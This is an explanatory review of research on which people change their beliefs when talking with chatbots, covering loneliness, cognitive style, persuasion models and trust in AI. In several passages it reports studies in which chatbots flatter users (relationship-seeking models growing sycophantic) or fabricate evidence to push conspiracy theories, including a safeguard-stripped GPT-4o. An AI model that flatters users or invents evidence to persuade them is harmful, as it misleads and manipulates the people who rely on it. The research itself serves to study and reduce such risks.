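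People who were lonelier than other participants at the start of the trial were generally still lonelier than others at the end. That would happen even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, so it doesn't show that lonely people responded differently. People more prone to becoming attached to others also tended to be lonelier at the end. De Freitas points out that the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether using a chatbot was better or worse than not using one.

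A newer trial did compare a chatbot with human company. For two weeks, people talked with a supportive chatbot, talked with a random peer or kept a daily journal, Lila Metko writes in the newsletter *BrainPost*. According to De Freitas, the chatbot reduced loneliness less than the peer did. He adds that the peers had first met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

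None of these studies measured whether a chatbot changed anyone's mind about a claim. If loneliness leads to belief change, it could be because lonely people spend more hours with chatbots, see them as people and so trust them, or have fewer people around to question a new belief.

### More hours with chatbots

There is decent evidence that people who lack company use chatbots for it and keep doing so. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to use Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, for companionship. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the same service, 439 of whom responded again about a year later. Those who used it more intensively at the start still did so (a standardised coefficient of 0.43), and they also used it more for companionship and told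 it more about themselves. The 63% who didn't respond to the second survey may have been quite different from those who did.

It is much less clear that extra hours change beliefs. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot insert arguments about universal basic income into ordinary conversations, they found no significant effect in any of seven weekly surveys, and the estimates did not clearly grow over time. The estimated effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who'd had a conversation suited to the topic in the last 24 hours, and 0.059 among those who'd had one in the last seven days. This comparison is weak because the groups depend on what people chose to discuss, but the effect seems more likely to fade than to accumulate.

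Repeated conversations may matter more for beliefs about the chatbot itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with its user. About 2,000 British adults talked with a version of it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the end, those who had the relationship-seeking versions believed more strongly that AI is actually conscious, by 4.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate trial with only one conversation, the difference was 0.9 points and not statistically significant.

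These beliefs are about the chatbot itself, which was present in every conversation, whereas basic income rarely came up. That might explain why repetition seems to matter here. But Kirk and colleagues asked the one-conversation group about consciousness a month after the conversation, and the other group on the last day of using the chatbot. The larger effect could therefore come from recency instead of repetition.

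Spending time with a chatbot, or depending on one, does not show that a person's beliefs have changed. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because these participants increasingly wanted the AI while liking it less. The researchers measured wanting by asking how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over, and someone could feel very sad about that without having changed any beliefs.

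People also depend on chatbots in different ways. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries about compulsive chatbot use. They distinguish people who depend on a chatbot as a companion from people who compulsively pursue information down "epistemic rabbit holes". The second group seems at least as likely to change their beliefs, and they may not be lonely.

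### Seeing the chatbot as a person

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and colleagues proposed that lonely people make up for a lack of company by anthropomorphising, or seeing human qualities in things that aren't human. In a 2008 paper, they reported that lonelier people attributed more of a mind to gadgets, such as an alarm clock that rolls away so its owner has to get up. In another experiment, they gave people false personality test results. People told to expect a lonely future then reported stronger belief in supernatural agents, such as ghosts and God, than people told to expect lasting relationships.

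The second experiment suggests that feeling lonely can itself affect what people believe. However, the gadget study had only about 20 participants. Jennifer Bartz and colleagues repeated it with 178 people in 2016 and again found that loneliness was linked to anthropomorphism, but attachment anxiety was a better predictor.

Research with chatbots also suggests that wanting closeness may matter more than being lonely. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with Replika or play word games for 21 days. They expected lonelier people to anthropomorphise the chatbot more, but a stronger desire for social connection predicted this and loneliness did not.

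Banks and Li tested whether people's well-being affects how they respond to an AI that seems to have a mind. Passers-by at places such as fairs and a museum read that a Replika character either did or didn't have a mind, then talked with it for 15 minutes. Seeing the AI as able to think and act was linked to its appeal as a companion only among people who already found their lives meaningful. This is some evidence against the theory that people use AI to compensate for missing relationships, which implies that the link should be strongest in people with low well-being. However, the outcome was still the AI's appeal, not whether people believed what it told them.

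Even if lonely people see chatbots as more human, they may not find them more persuasive. Esther Boissin and colleagues reported in 2025 that conversations with AI reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much whether or not people thought they were talking with a human expert. Participants in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* liked the social chatbot, rating it above 6 out of 7 on average, but their beliefs changed no more when it corrected its own mistake than when a webpage corrected it. The study was small and could have missed a modest difference, and it didn't measure loneliness.

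People can become attached to a chatbot without mistaking it for a person. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and interviewed 30. Participants described deep attachments but denied that the chatbot had "real" human qualities such as sentience. Part of the appeal was that the chatbot, unlike a person, was always available and endlessly tolerant.

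A chatbot that acts like a friend may also be more agreeable. When Kirk and colleagues raised a model's relationship-seeking from the lowest setting they tested to the highest, its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. If such a chatbot changed lonely people's beliefs more, the reason could be that they saw it as a friend or that they responded more to being agreed with.

### Fewer people to question a new belief

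Isolation is more relevant here than loneliness because a new belief goes unchallenged only if nobody hears about it or nobody objects. In the earlier calculation, ten agreeable replies from a chatbot raised a user's confidence in a claim from 5% to about 75%. If a friend then raises a doubt that divides the odds by five, confidence falls to about 38%, and a second such friend lowers it to about 11%. An isolated person could therefore end up far more convinced than someone with such friends, without being more susceptible to the chatbot.

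Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensively spent somewhat less time with others in person (coefficient −0.17). They measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced it or people who already had little contact used the chatbot more.

An experiment gives better evidence about cause. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. People given the sycophantic AI spent no less time with others than people given the neutral one, but they were slightly less satisfied with that time (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

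In a separate experiment with a single conversation, people who talked with a sycophantic AI were more likely to feel that they had already discussed their situation enough (0.26 standard deviations). So even people with plenty of friends could hear fewer doubts after talking to a chatbot, because they no longer feel a need to bring the subject up with them. But in the three-week study, people who used the sycophantic AI were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one. People also mostly discussed everyday problems, and friends might object more strongly if someone told them that a chatbot was conscious.

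### Loneliness, fraud and unusual beliefs

Older research outside AI links loneliness to fraud, whose victims have usually believed something false that a stranger told them. Peter Lichtenberg and colleagues reported in 2013 that 14% of older Americans with the most depression and the least fulfilled social needs had been victims of fraud, compared with about 4% of others. But scammers may also target people who seem lonely, or reach them more easily because they answer the phone. The comparison also can't separate loneliness from depression.

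Kinga Bierwiaczonek and colleagues followed 2,215 Norwegians for almost three decades, from adolescence into midlife. In a 2024 paper, they reported that people who were lonely as teenagers, or who grew lonelier over the years, were more inclined to believe in conspiracies in midlife. The long follow-up provides unusually good evidence that the loneliness came before the midlife survey, but weaker evidence that it changed anyone's beliefs, because the study had no earlier measure of conspiracy belief.

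The link between loneliness and psychosis is about as strong as many of those for schizotypy. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 13 studies with 15,647 participants, Bronwyn Michalska da Rocha and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between loneliness and psychotic symptoms, though the results varied greatly between studies. Loneliness might encourage suspicious explanations of other people's behaviour, but suspicion could also cause loneliness, since someone who believes the neighbours are spying on them has good reason to avoid them. The same uncertainty would apply to a chatbot study that found more delusion-like beliefs among lonelier people. Such a study would also need to measure schizotypy.

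### Data for a direct test

Kirk and colleagues already have data that could show whether loneliness affects belief change with AI. They measured loneliness on an eight-question UCLA scale before the first conversation. About 1,000 participants then discussed British policy with an AI that argued in favour of a proposal, and rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation. This produced up to 20 measurements of belief change per person over four weeks, which together are much more reliable than a single measurement.

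Everyone in this group heard persuasive arguments, so a correlation between loneliness and changes in support could partly reflect lonely people answering more or less consistently than others. But the researchers randomly assigned how much the AI sought a relationship, which let them test whether relationship-seeking increased persuasion or belief in AI consciousness more for lonely people than for others.

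On some outcomes, the trial could detect only a fairly large difference between lonelier and less lonely people. Relationship-seeking moved people's view of the AI from tool towards friend by an average of 14.5 points out of 100. Judging from the margin of error, a comparison between the lonelier and less lonely halves of the sample would reliably detect a difference in this effect only if it were about eight points or more, which is over half the average effect.

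## Cognitive style

Cognitive style could affect how well people judge arguments. People who reflect before answering are less inclined to believe conspiracy theories and better at telling true news from false. However, they won't necessarily change their minds less when talking to a chatbot, because a good argument should persuade them more. Reflection may also do little to protect users from plausible claims they can't check.

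### Measures of cognitive style

*On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes intelligence, the capacity to work something out, from the willingness to do so, which is part of cognitive style.

Reflective thinking is the tendency to question the first answer that comes to mind. Psychologists often measure it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In one of its three problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars:

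x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so x = 0.05

In one question on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents. The arithmetic is easy, so a wrong answer suggests that someone didn't check their first thought. But the test also partly measures ability. Among 279 students in Pennycook and colleagues' first study, scores on a longer version correlated at 0.41 with vocabulary and 0.38 with numeracy.

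Researchers measure need for cognition by asking people how much they enjoy thinking hard. In Pennycook and colleagues' second study, it correlated only weakly (0.20) with performance on problems whose intuitive answer is wrong.

Actively open-minded thinking is the willingness to look for evidence against one's own beliefs and to revise them. Need for closure is the wish for a definite answer and a dislike of ambiguity. Someone high in need for closure might settle on the first explanation a chatbot offers and then resist a better one, so they would seem easy to persuade in one conversation and stubborn in the next.

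### Links with conspiracy belief

Bowes, Costello and Tasimi (2023), in *The Conspiratorial Mind*, pooled 170 studies of the traits that go with belief in conspiracy theories.

| | Correlation with conspiracy belief | Variation it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.25 | 6% |
| Reflective thinking | −0.17 | 3% |
| Intelligence | −0.16 | 3% |
| Need for cognition | −0.14 | 2% |
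| Need for closure | 0.10 | 1% |

All of these correlations are weaker than the one for schizotypy, which is nearly 0.4, and some vary widely between studies. For need for cognition, the underlying correlation has a standard deviation of 0.15 across studies, so in roughly one study in six, people who enjoy thinking hard would be no less inclined towards conspiracy theories than anyone else. For intelligence, the correlation is about −0.2 when researchers test general intelligence or verbal reasoning, but only −0.06 when people rate their own intelligence.

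The result for need for closure is the least certain. *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) combined it with the need for structure and found a correlation of 0.05, which was not significant. The correlation rose to 0.09 when analysed separately from other thinking styles, and to 0.14 after a correction for publication bias.

It is also unclear whether reflection itself lowers conspiracy belief. Viren Swami and colleagues reported in 2014 that prompting people to think analytically reduced it, but later replications with large samples failed. Training may work better than a brief prompt. *Reflection predicts and leads to decreased conspiracy belief* (2025) reports that training people to avoid reasoning errors reduced their conspiracy beliefs in a non-Western sample.

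Imhoff and Bertlich (2024) point out in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* that most questionnaires ask about implausible conspiracy theories, so the correlations with cognitive style may not be specific to conspiracy theories. In one study they describe, German participants rated invented conspiracy theories that other people had judged plausible or implausible. Those who did worse on the reflection test agreed more with the implausible theories, but test performance was unrelated to agreement with the plausible ones.

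In a second experiment, participants read about an event and several explanations for it, one of which was a conspiracy. Over three rounds, they received new evidence that supported either the conspiracy or a rival explanation. People who described themselves as rational thinkers endorsed the conspiracy less than others did when the evidence favoured the rival, but thinking style made no detectable difference when the evidence favoured the conspiracy. Reflective people therefore seem to reject poorly supported claims, whether or not those claims involve a conspiracy.

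### Telling true news from false

A person who calls every headline false will catch all the false ones without any skill. Researchers therefore separate discrimination, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, from response bias, a general tendency to answer "true" or "false". *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) measured both using 256,337 judgements that 11,561 people made in 31 American experiments. On average, people judged 68% of headlines correctly.

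People who scored higher on the reflection test were better at telling true information from false (a coefficient of 0.66) and somewhat more inclined to answer "false" (−0.19), so their advantage came mostly from skill and a little from caution. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* also found that reflective people were better at telling true from false, and their advantage was about as large when they had to hurry. They may therefore recognise quickly that something is wrong, or know more, rather than rely on long deliberation.

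Sultan and colleagues found that education had no clear effect on discrimination. They did not examine need for cognition, actively open-minded thinking, need for closure or intelligence. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* describes the links between need for cognition and susceptibility to misinformation as limited or inconsistent once researchers account for general ability.

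Reflection may also have a drawback. In Sultan and colleagues' data, people were more likely to believe headlines that suited their politics, and this tendency was stronger among reflective people, possibly because they are better at finding reasons to believe what they already want to. If so, reflection could help someone resist a chatbot that contradicts them but do little to help them resist a sycophantic one.

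### Profound-sounding nonsense

A chatbot playing a mystical character may make few factual claims. Pennycook and colleagues studied how people respond to vague, grand language by taking sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" from websites that string buzzwords together at random. Students rated how profound each sentence was from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.6, and 27% of students gave the sentences an average rating above 3.

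More reflective students found the sentences less profound (correlation of −0.33). Among the second study's 187 online participants, the correlation between need for cognition and profundity ratings was −0.13 and not significant, but a sample that size would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.2 or more. People who said they trusted their intuition rated the sentences as more profound (0.30).

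Some people might find everything profound. To check this, Pennycook and colleagues added ordinary motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and subtracted each person's rating of the nonsense from their rating of the quotations. The difference correlated with performance on reasoning problems at 0.23 among 114 people, but at 0.10 among 232 people in the next study, which was not significant. The pooled correlation is about 0.14. Better reasoners are therefore probably a little better at spotting nonsense, but part of the original correlation may arise because they find statements of any kind less profound.

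These ratings also don't measure belief directly. A person can find a sentence about cosmic awakening profound, as they might a line of poetry, without concluding that their chatbot has awakened.

### Jumping to conclusions

Psychologists who study delusions have concentrated on a different habit, jumping to conclusions, which means deciding on very little evidence. They usually measure it with the beads task. One jar holds 85 red beads and 15 blue ones, and another holds 15 red and 85 blue. The researcher hides the jars and shows the participant beads from one of them, one at a time, until the participant feels ready to say which jar it is. Researchers typically count a decision after one or two beads as jumping to conclusions.

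Suppose both jars are equally likely at the start, the first two beads are red, and the researcher returns each bead to the jar. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that they came from the mostly red jar is:

(0.5 × 0.85²) / (0.5 × 0.85² + 0.5 × 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97

The probability that the beads come from the mostly red jar is 85% after one red bead, 97% after two and 99.5% after three, so stopping after two is not reckless. Stopping early is riskier when the jars are split 60 to 40, because two red beads then give only 69%, and it takes nine in a row to reach 97%.

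*Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* reports that people with psychosis or delusions made hasty decisions in most of more than 50 studies. *Assessing Impulsivity in Humans and Rodents* describes a meta-analysis of a task in which people see beads drawn from a hidden jar and decide which jar it is. People with delusions decided after fewer beads than people who had psychosis without delusions. Hasty decisions may be even more common in people with grandiose delusions, according to *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions*. That could be relevant to users who become convinced they have made a great discovery with a chatbot.

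The link may be much weaker than this long record suggests. *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* used fish instead of beads in the task, and found that 53% of 300 patients jumped to conclusions, compared with 41% of 51 healthy people. With so few healthy participants, the true gap could be anywhere from about −3 to 27 percentage points. Whether patients jumped to conclusions was also unrelated to how convinced they were of their delusions. Whatever the true gap, the habit is too common among healthy people to predict well who will develop a delusion.

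Some of the difference between patients and healthy people may come from how researchers test them. A patient on a hospital ward may have more reason than a paid volunteer to finish quickly. *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* notes that only three of 35 studies in one meta-analysis clearly reported the test conditions. People who jump to conclusions also tend to have poorer working memory, so the task may partly measure general cognitive difficulties.

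Most chatbot users don't have a psychotic disorder, so results for people without one are more relevant. So and Kwok (2015), in *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions*, compared 28 patients with 35 delusion-prone people and 32 people who weren't delusion-prone. The patients decided faster than both other groups, but the delusion-prone people were no hastier than the third group, and were less hasty on the easier, 85-to-15 version of the task. The study doesn't support the idea that haste increases steadily with delusion-proneness, though groups this small could have missed a correlation of up to about 0.3.

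Schizotypy may not involve poor reasoning about chance. In *Latent Profile Analysis of Schizotypy and Paranormal Belief*, groups with weaker paranormal beliefs were better at judging whether events were random, while schizotypy made almost no difference.

People with delusions can be slow to give up a belief as well as quick to form it. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics* reports a medium-to-large link between inflexible beliefs and conviction in delusions. Some of the tests include questions about the delusion itself, which inflates the link. The evidence in healthy people is too poor to support a conclusion. A person with both habits might quickly accept a chatbot's suggestion and keep believing it after the chatbot retracts it.

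### The two-route account of persuasion

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the 1980s to explain when the quality of an argument matters. McGuire's model separates taking in a message from accepting it, whereas theirs is about why people accept it. On the central route, people think through the arguments and respond to their quality. On the peripheral route, they rely on cues such as the speaker's confidence or the number of arguments. People are more likely to take the central route when they are able and motivated to think about the arguments.

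A simplified version treats belief change as a mixture of the two:

change = e × argument strength + (1 − e) × cue strength

Here e is how much a person relies on the arguments themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a strong argument is worth 20 points, a weak one nothing, and a confident tone 10. Suppose also that reflective people have an e of 0.8 and less reflective people an e of 0.3.

| | Strong argument | Weak argument | Average |
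|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective | 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 10 |
| Less reflective | 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13 | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 10 |

Reflective people should be harder to persuade with weak arguments and easier to persuade with strong ones. They would therefore look more persuadable in a study that used only strong arguments, and less persuadable in one that used only weak arguments. A study that used both kinds equally would find no relationship between reflection and belief change, even though reflection affects how people respond to each kind.

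Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris tested this prediction in 1983 and found that the quality of an argument made more difference to students high in need for cognition. The experiment Imhoff and Bertlich describe supports only half of the prediction, because rational thinkers were no more inclined than others to accept a conspiracy when the evidence supported it. That evidence may have been simple enough for everyone to follow. Jones and colleagues found that chatbots had more difficulty persuading people who enjoy thinking hard, but this result should also be analyzed separately for chatbots that argued for right answers and those that argued for wrong ones.

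### Claims that the user can't check

A chatbot can produce many specific, relevant claims in a few seconds, and some may be false. Reflection can help people notice a contradiction or an irrelevant point, but it can't tell them whether a clinical trial took place. In the two-route account, people are persuaded by how strong an argument seems. If an invented trial seems as convincing as a real one, reflection would make people more susceptible: in the example above, reflective people would move 18 points towards the falsehood and less reflective people 13.

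The number of claims alone may also persuade less reflective people. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo gave students either three or nine arguments for a new exam. Students who had little stake in the issue were more persuaded by nine, even when the arguments were weak. Students with a personal stake responded to the quality of the arguments, and adding more weak ones did not make them more likely to agree. But resisting weak arguments in this way depends on being able to tell that they are weak.

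Users can still consider how reliable the chatbot is. Suppose someone is 5% confident that a supplement prevents migraines, and a chatbot describes five trials that all found a benefit. A real trial has an 80% chance of finding a benefit if the supplement works and a 20% chance if it doesn't. How confident the user should become depends on what they assume about the chatbot.

| Assumption about the chatbot | Confidence after five trials |
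|---|---|
| It reports real trials accurately | 98% |
| Each trial has a separate 30% chance of being invented | 60% |
| There is a 30% chance that it invented all five | 8% |

In the last row, five trials raise confidence by only about three points, because a chatbot that invents evidence would have reported five positive trials whether or not the supplement worked. A user who never considers that the evidence might be invented could end up 98% confident in a falsehood. Knowing how often and when chatbots invent evidence may therefore protect people more than a reflective style does.

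### Gullibility and responsiveness to evidence

Suppose a chatbot invents five trials of a supplement that does not work, and a user's confidence that it works rises from 5% to 90%. This conversation alone can't show whether the user is gullible or responsive to evidence, because both kinds of people would accept a claim backed by good-looking evidence. Gullible people accept claims even when the support is poor, whereas people who are responsive to evidence change their minds more when the evidence is better.

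To tell them apart, we need to know what the user would have done in other circumstances. The middle column of this table shows a separate conversation in which the chatbot offers only a vague anecdote, and the last column shows what happens if the user later learns that the trials were invented.

| | After five invented trials | After a vague anecdote instead | After learning the trials were invented |
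|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 90% | 8% | 6% |
| Gullible | 90% | 80% | 6% |
| Inflexible | 90% | 8% | 85% |

Gullible and responsive people differ only in how they react to the anecdote. Both abandon the belief when they hear that the trials were fake, since a gullible person accepts the correction as readily as the original claim. An inflexible person, who responded to evidence when forming the belief but no longer does, keeps it despite the correction.

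Accepting a well-argued falsehood from a chatbot doesn't make someone gullible. It may still be a reasoning mistake if the person knew that the chatbot often invents trials, because they ignored evidence about the source. Someone who had no reason to suspect this reasoned well from bad information.

The same ambiguity affects beliefs that move towards the truth. The conspiracy believers who became less confident in *Just the Facts* may have been responding to good counterevidence, or some may have been willing to agree with whatever the AI told them. To find out, researchers could give the same people strong arguments for some claims and weak arguments for others, choosing at random which claims get which, and calculate:

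responsiveness = change after strong arguments − change after weak arguments

Belief change after weak arguments would measure gullibility. Half of the claims in each group should be false, so that researchers can tell whether people respond to the truth or only to how convincing an argument sounds.

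## Who changes their mind in chatbot experiments

Researchers need to see how similar people react when a chatbot argues for different sides of a question to tell a gullible person from one who responds to evidence. A few teams have run such experiments, or similar ones, and recorded some of their participants' traits. Trust in AI, the expectation that what a chatbot says is dependable, has the best evidence as a predictor of belief change. It is a better predictor of how much people change their minds than general personality traits are, but it explains little of the variation between people.

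### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues describe four studies with 3,996 American adults. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, gave their reasons for believing and doubting it, and rated their confidence in an AI-written summary of it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue, which left everyone room to move either way. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. People sent four or five messages on average, and conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes.

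In the first, second and fourth studies, the researchers allowed the chatbots to invent evidence. In the third, they told the chatbot to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Study | Chatbot | Average change when it argued for the theory | Average change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
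| 3 | Standard GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two studies, the chatbot raised belief in the theories about as much as it lowered it, even though an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In the second study, GPT-4o gave one participant fabricated evidence that the government sprays chemtrails to control people's behaviour, and the participant's confidence in this claim rose from 49% to 99%.

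Arguing for a theory made many people slightly more confident in it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to give it up almost completely, a difference the averages don't show. In the first study, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

The accuracy instruction cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds but made little difference to the fall in belief. Part of the reason is that GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing accurate facts, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as without the instruction. It could still mislead people by choosing true facts that looked suspicious and leaving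 out their context.

GPT-5.2, the remaining model in the fourth study, argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was instructed to. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points on average. So people with the same traits, talking to chatbots with the same instructions, could move 20 points towards a conspiracy theory or 14 points away from it, depending on which company's model they got.

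Before they left, participants who had heard arguments for a theory learned that the chatbot might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first study, their confidence in the theory then fell by 19 points, to about six points below where it had started. The chemtrails participant ended at 10%. Because the 19-point drop is an average, some participants may still have kept the new belief. Comparing their traits with everyone else's would be a good way to look for inflexible reasoners, since researchers can't distinguish them from responsive ones until both have received a correction.

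People's willingness to share a theory changed quite differently from their belief in it. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory lowered the share who would publicly post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by no more than nine points with any model. Changes in belief correlated only moderately with changes in posting (0.34 to 0.41), so a trait that predicts private belief change may not reliably predict who spreads the belief.

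### Finding the people who moved most

Costello and colleagues pooled the four studies to look for traits that predict susceptibility. For any group of people, they compared two averages:

swing = change when the chatbot argued for the theory − change when it argued against

If a group's confidence rises by 15 points in the first case and falls by 13 in the second, its swing is 28. The studies had no control group, but this matters less than in a one-sided experiment. Anything that shifts a group's ratings regardless of what the chatbot argues, such as careless answering, affects both averages and cancels out of the swing. In the standard moderator model, this shift is the b1 term.

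Costello and colleagues used a causal forest, a machine-learning method built from many decision trees, to estimate the swing for different kinds of people. A tree splits the participants into two groups by some characteristic, for example whether their trust in AI is above or below 4 out of 7. It uses whichever split makes the two groups' swings differ most, and then splits each group again. The forest grows many trees on random portions of the data and combines them, so that each person's estimate comes from people who repeatedly land in the same groups as they do. Unlike a standard moderator model, a forest can find combinations of traits that nobody thought to look for, or a swing that rises and then falls as a trait increases. It is also more likely to find patterns by chance, and Costello and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

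The forest estimated a swing of 17.5 points for the quarter of participants who seemed hardest to move and 39.1 points for the quarter who seemed easiest. Costello and colleagues take this as evidence of large differences between people, which is doubtful because the forest could also split people by which chatbot they had talked with. Adding up the figures in the table gives a swing of about 16 points for GPT-4o with the accuracy instruction and about 40 for each of the three newer models. A forest that split people only by chatbot could have produced much the same range. The swing also varied by theory. It was 38.7 points for the claim that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51.

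The results for individual traits are more convincing, because at least the main ones compare people with others in the same study.

| Characteristic | Difference in the swing |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI | +5.4 points per standard deviation |
| Frequent AI use | −4.2 points |
| Education | −1.6 points |
| Gender | Women moved about 4 points more when the chatbot argued against a theory, with no clear difference when it argued for one |
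| Politics, religiosity, race and age | Nothing reliable |

The p-value for education implies a standard error of about 0.8 points. If the estimates for politics, religiosity and age had similar margins of error, their null results make effects larger than about three points per standard deviation unlikely. But all participants were unsure of their theory, and their average age was 59 in the first two studies, so the results may not hold for committed believers or teenagers.

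Trust in AI was the strongest predictor, but still a weak one. If the 5.4-point difference in the swing divides evenly, it is about 2.7 points in each direction. Judging from the margins of error in the first study, individual belief changes had a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. That makes the correlation between trust and belief change about 0.13, so trust accounts for less than 2% of the variation. By comparison, the accuracy instruction, a safeguard that applies to all users, reduced the average rise in belief by about seven points.

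Frequent chatbot users changed their minds less than other participants. People who talk with chatbots every day have more conversations that could persuade them, but each one may have less effect. Perhaps they have seen chatbots make mistakes, or perhaps sceptical people are comfortable using chatbots because they don't expect to be swayed. People chose how often to use AI, so the result doesn't show that frequent use itself makes them harder to persuade.

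Trust in AI and use of AI are probably correlated, since people are more likely to use something they trust. If the two effects are additive, someone one standard deviation above average on both would have a swing only 1.2 points larger than average (5.4 for trust minus 4.2 for use). People who trust AI but rarely use it would have the largest swings.

Another problem with the pooled analysis is that it left out conversations in which the chatbot didn't argue its assigned side, and nearly all of these came from the group that was supposed to hear arguments for a theory. If chatbots refused more often for certain theories or certain kinds of people, the two groups were no longer perfectly comparable.

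### Earlier evidence on trust and resistance

The link with trust in AI first appeared in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it over three rounds. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. The drop in the first experiment had not faded two months later.

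The researchers tested whether the effect varied with age, race, gender, education, political views, religiosity, and familiarity with and use of generative AI. In a model that included all of these, only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently predicted a larger effect. The conversation also worked less well on people who considered the theory important to their worldview. Among those who rated it most important, belief still fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group, though the margin of error ranged from almost zero to 11 points.

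An early causal forest had similar results. It estimated that every group became less convinced, by about 7 to 21 points depending on the kind of person. The typical estimate for people with the least trust in AI was a drop of about 10 points. Age ranked among the most important variables in this forest but had no reliable effect in the later one. Use of AI had no consistent effect in 2024 but a clear one in 2026. The population of AI users changed greatly between the two projects, so the change in this effect could be real, or it could be noise.

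Some participants explained in the chat why they weren't persuaded. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) reanalyzed the 2024 transcripts and report in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that resistance was central among the people most invested in their own theories. Some treated the chatbot as a naive person. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another was reluctant to accept official sources as proof of anything, which fits the statistical result for institutional trust. When a chatbot cites government reports, they carry little weight with someone who thinks the government is lying. But these remarks don't prove that distrust caused the resistance, because people who have already decided not to change their minds may use any objection they can find.

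Party loyalty seems to matter much less. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested conversations about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Both experiments had control groups and took place within two weeks of the event. The conversations lowered belief by about seven points, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the parties, even though Republicans were more convinced at the start.

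### The claim that only susceptible people are persuaded

*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the Talk2AI project, in which 770 Italians had four weekly conversations with a chatbot about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Each person kept the same topic and model throughout. Before each conversation, they answered questions about their trust in chatbots, need for cognition and Big Five traits. Afterwards, they used a slider to rate how much the conversation had changed their views.

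Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of reported opinion change. People who were more agreeable, more extraverted or higher in need for cognition also reported more change. Carrillo and colleagues found the same broad pattern with two quite different statistical methods, so it is somewhat less likely to be an artifact of either method.

However, people in these data reported how much a chat had changed their views, rather than rating a claim before and after it, as they usually would in an experiment on belief change. Someone who reports a change of 60 out of 100 may have changed their mind, or may be giving the chatbot credit for an interesting discussion. Carrillo and colleagues advise reading this answer as a subjective sense of having been influenced. When they asked how strong people's original arguments were, most answers were close to those from the week before.

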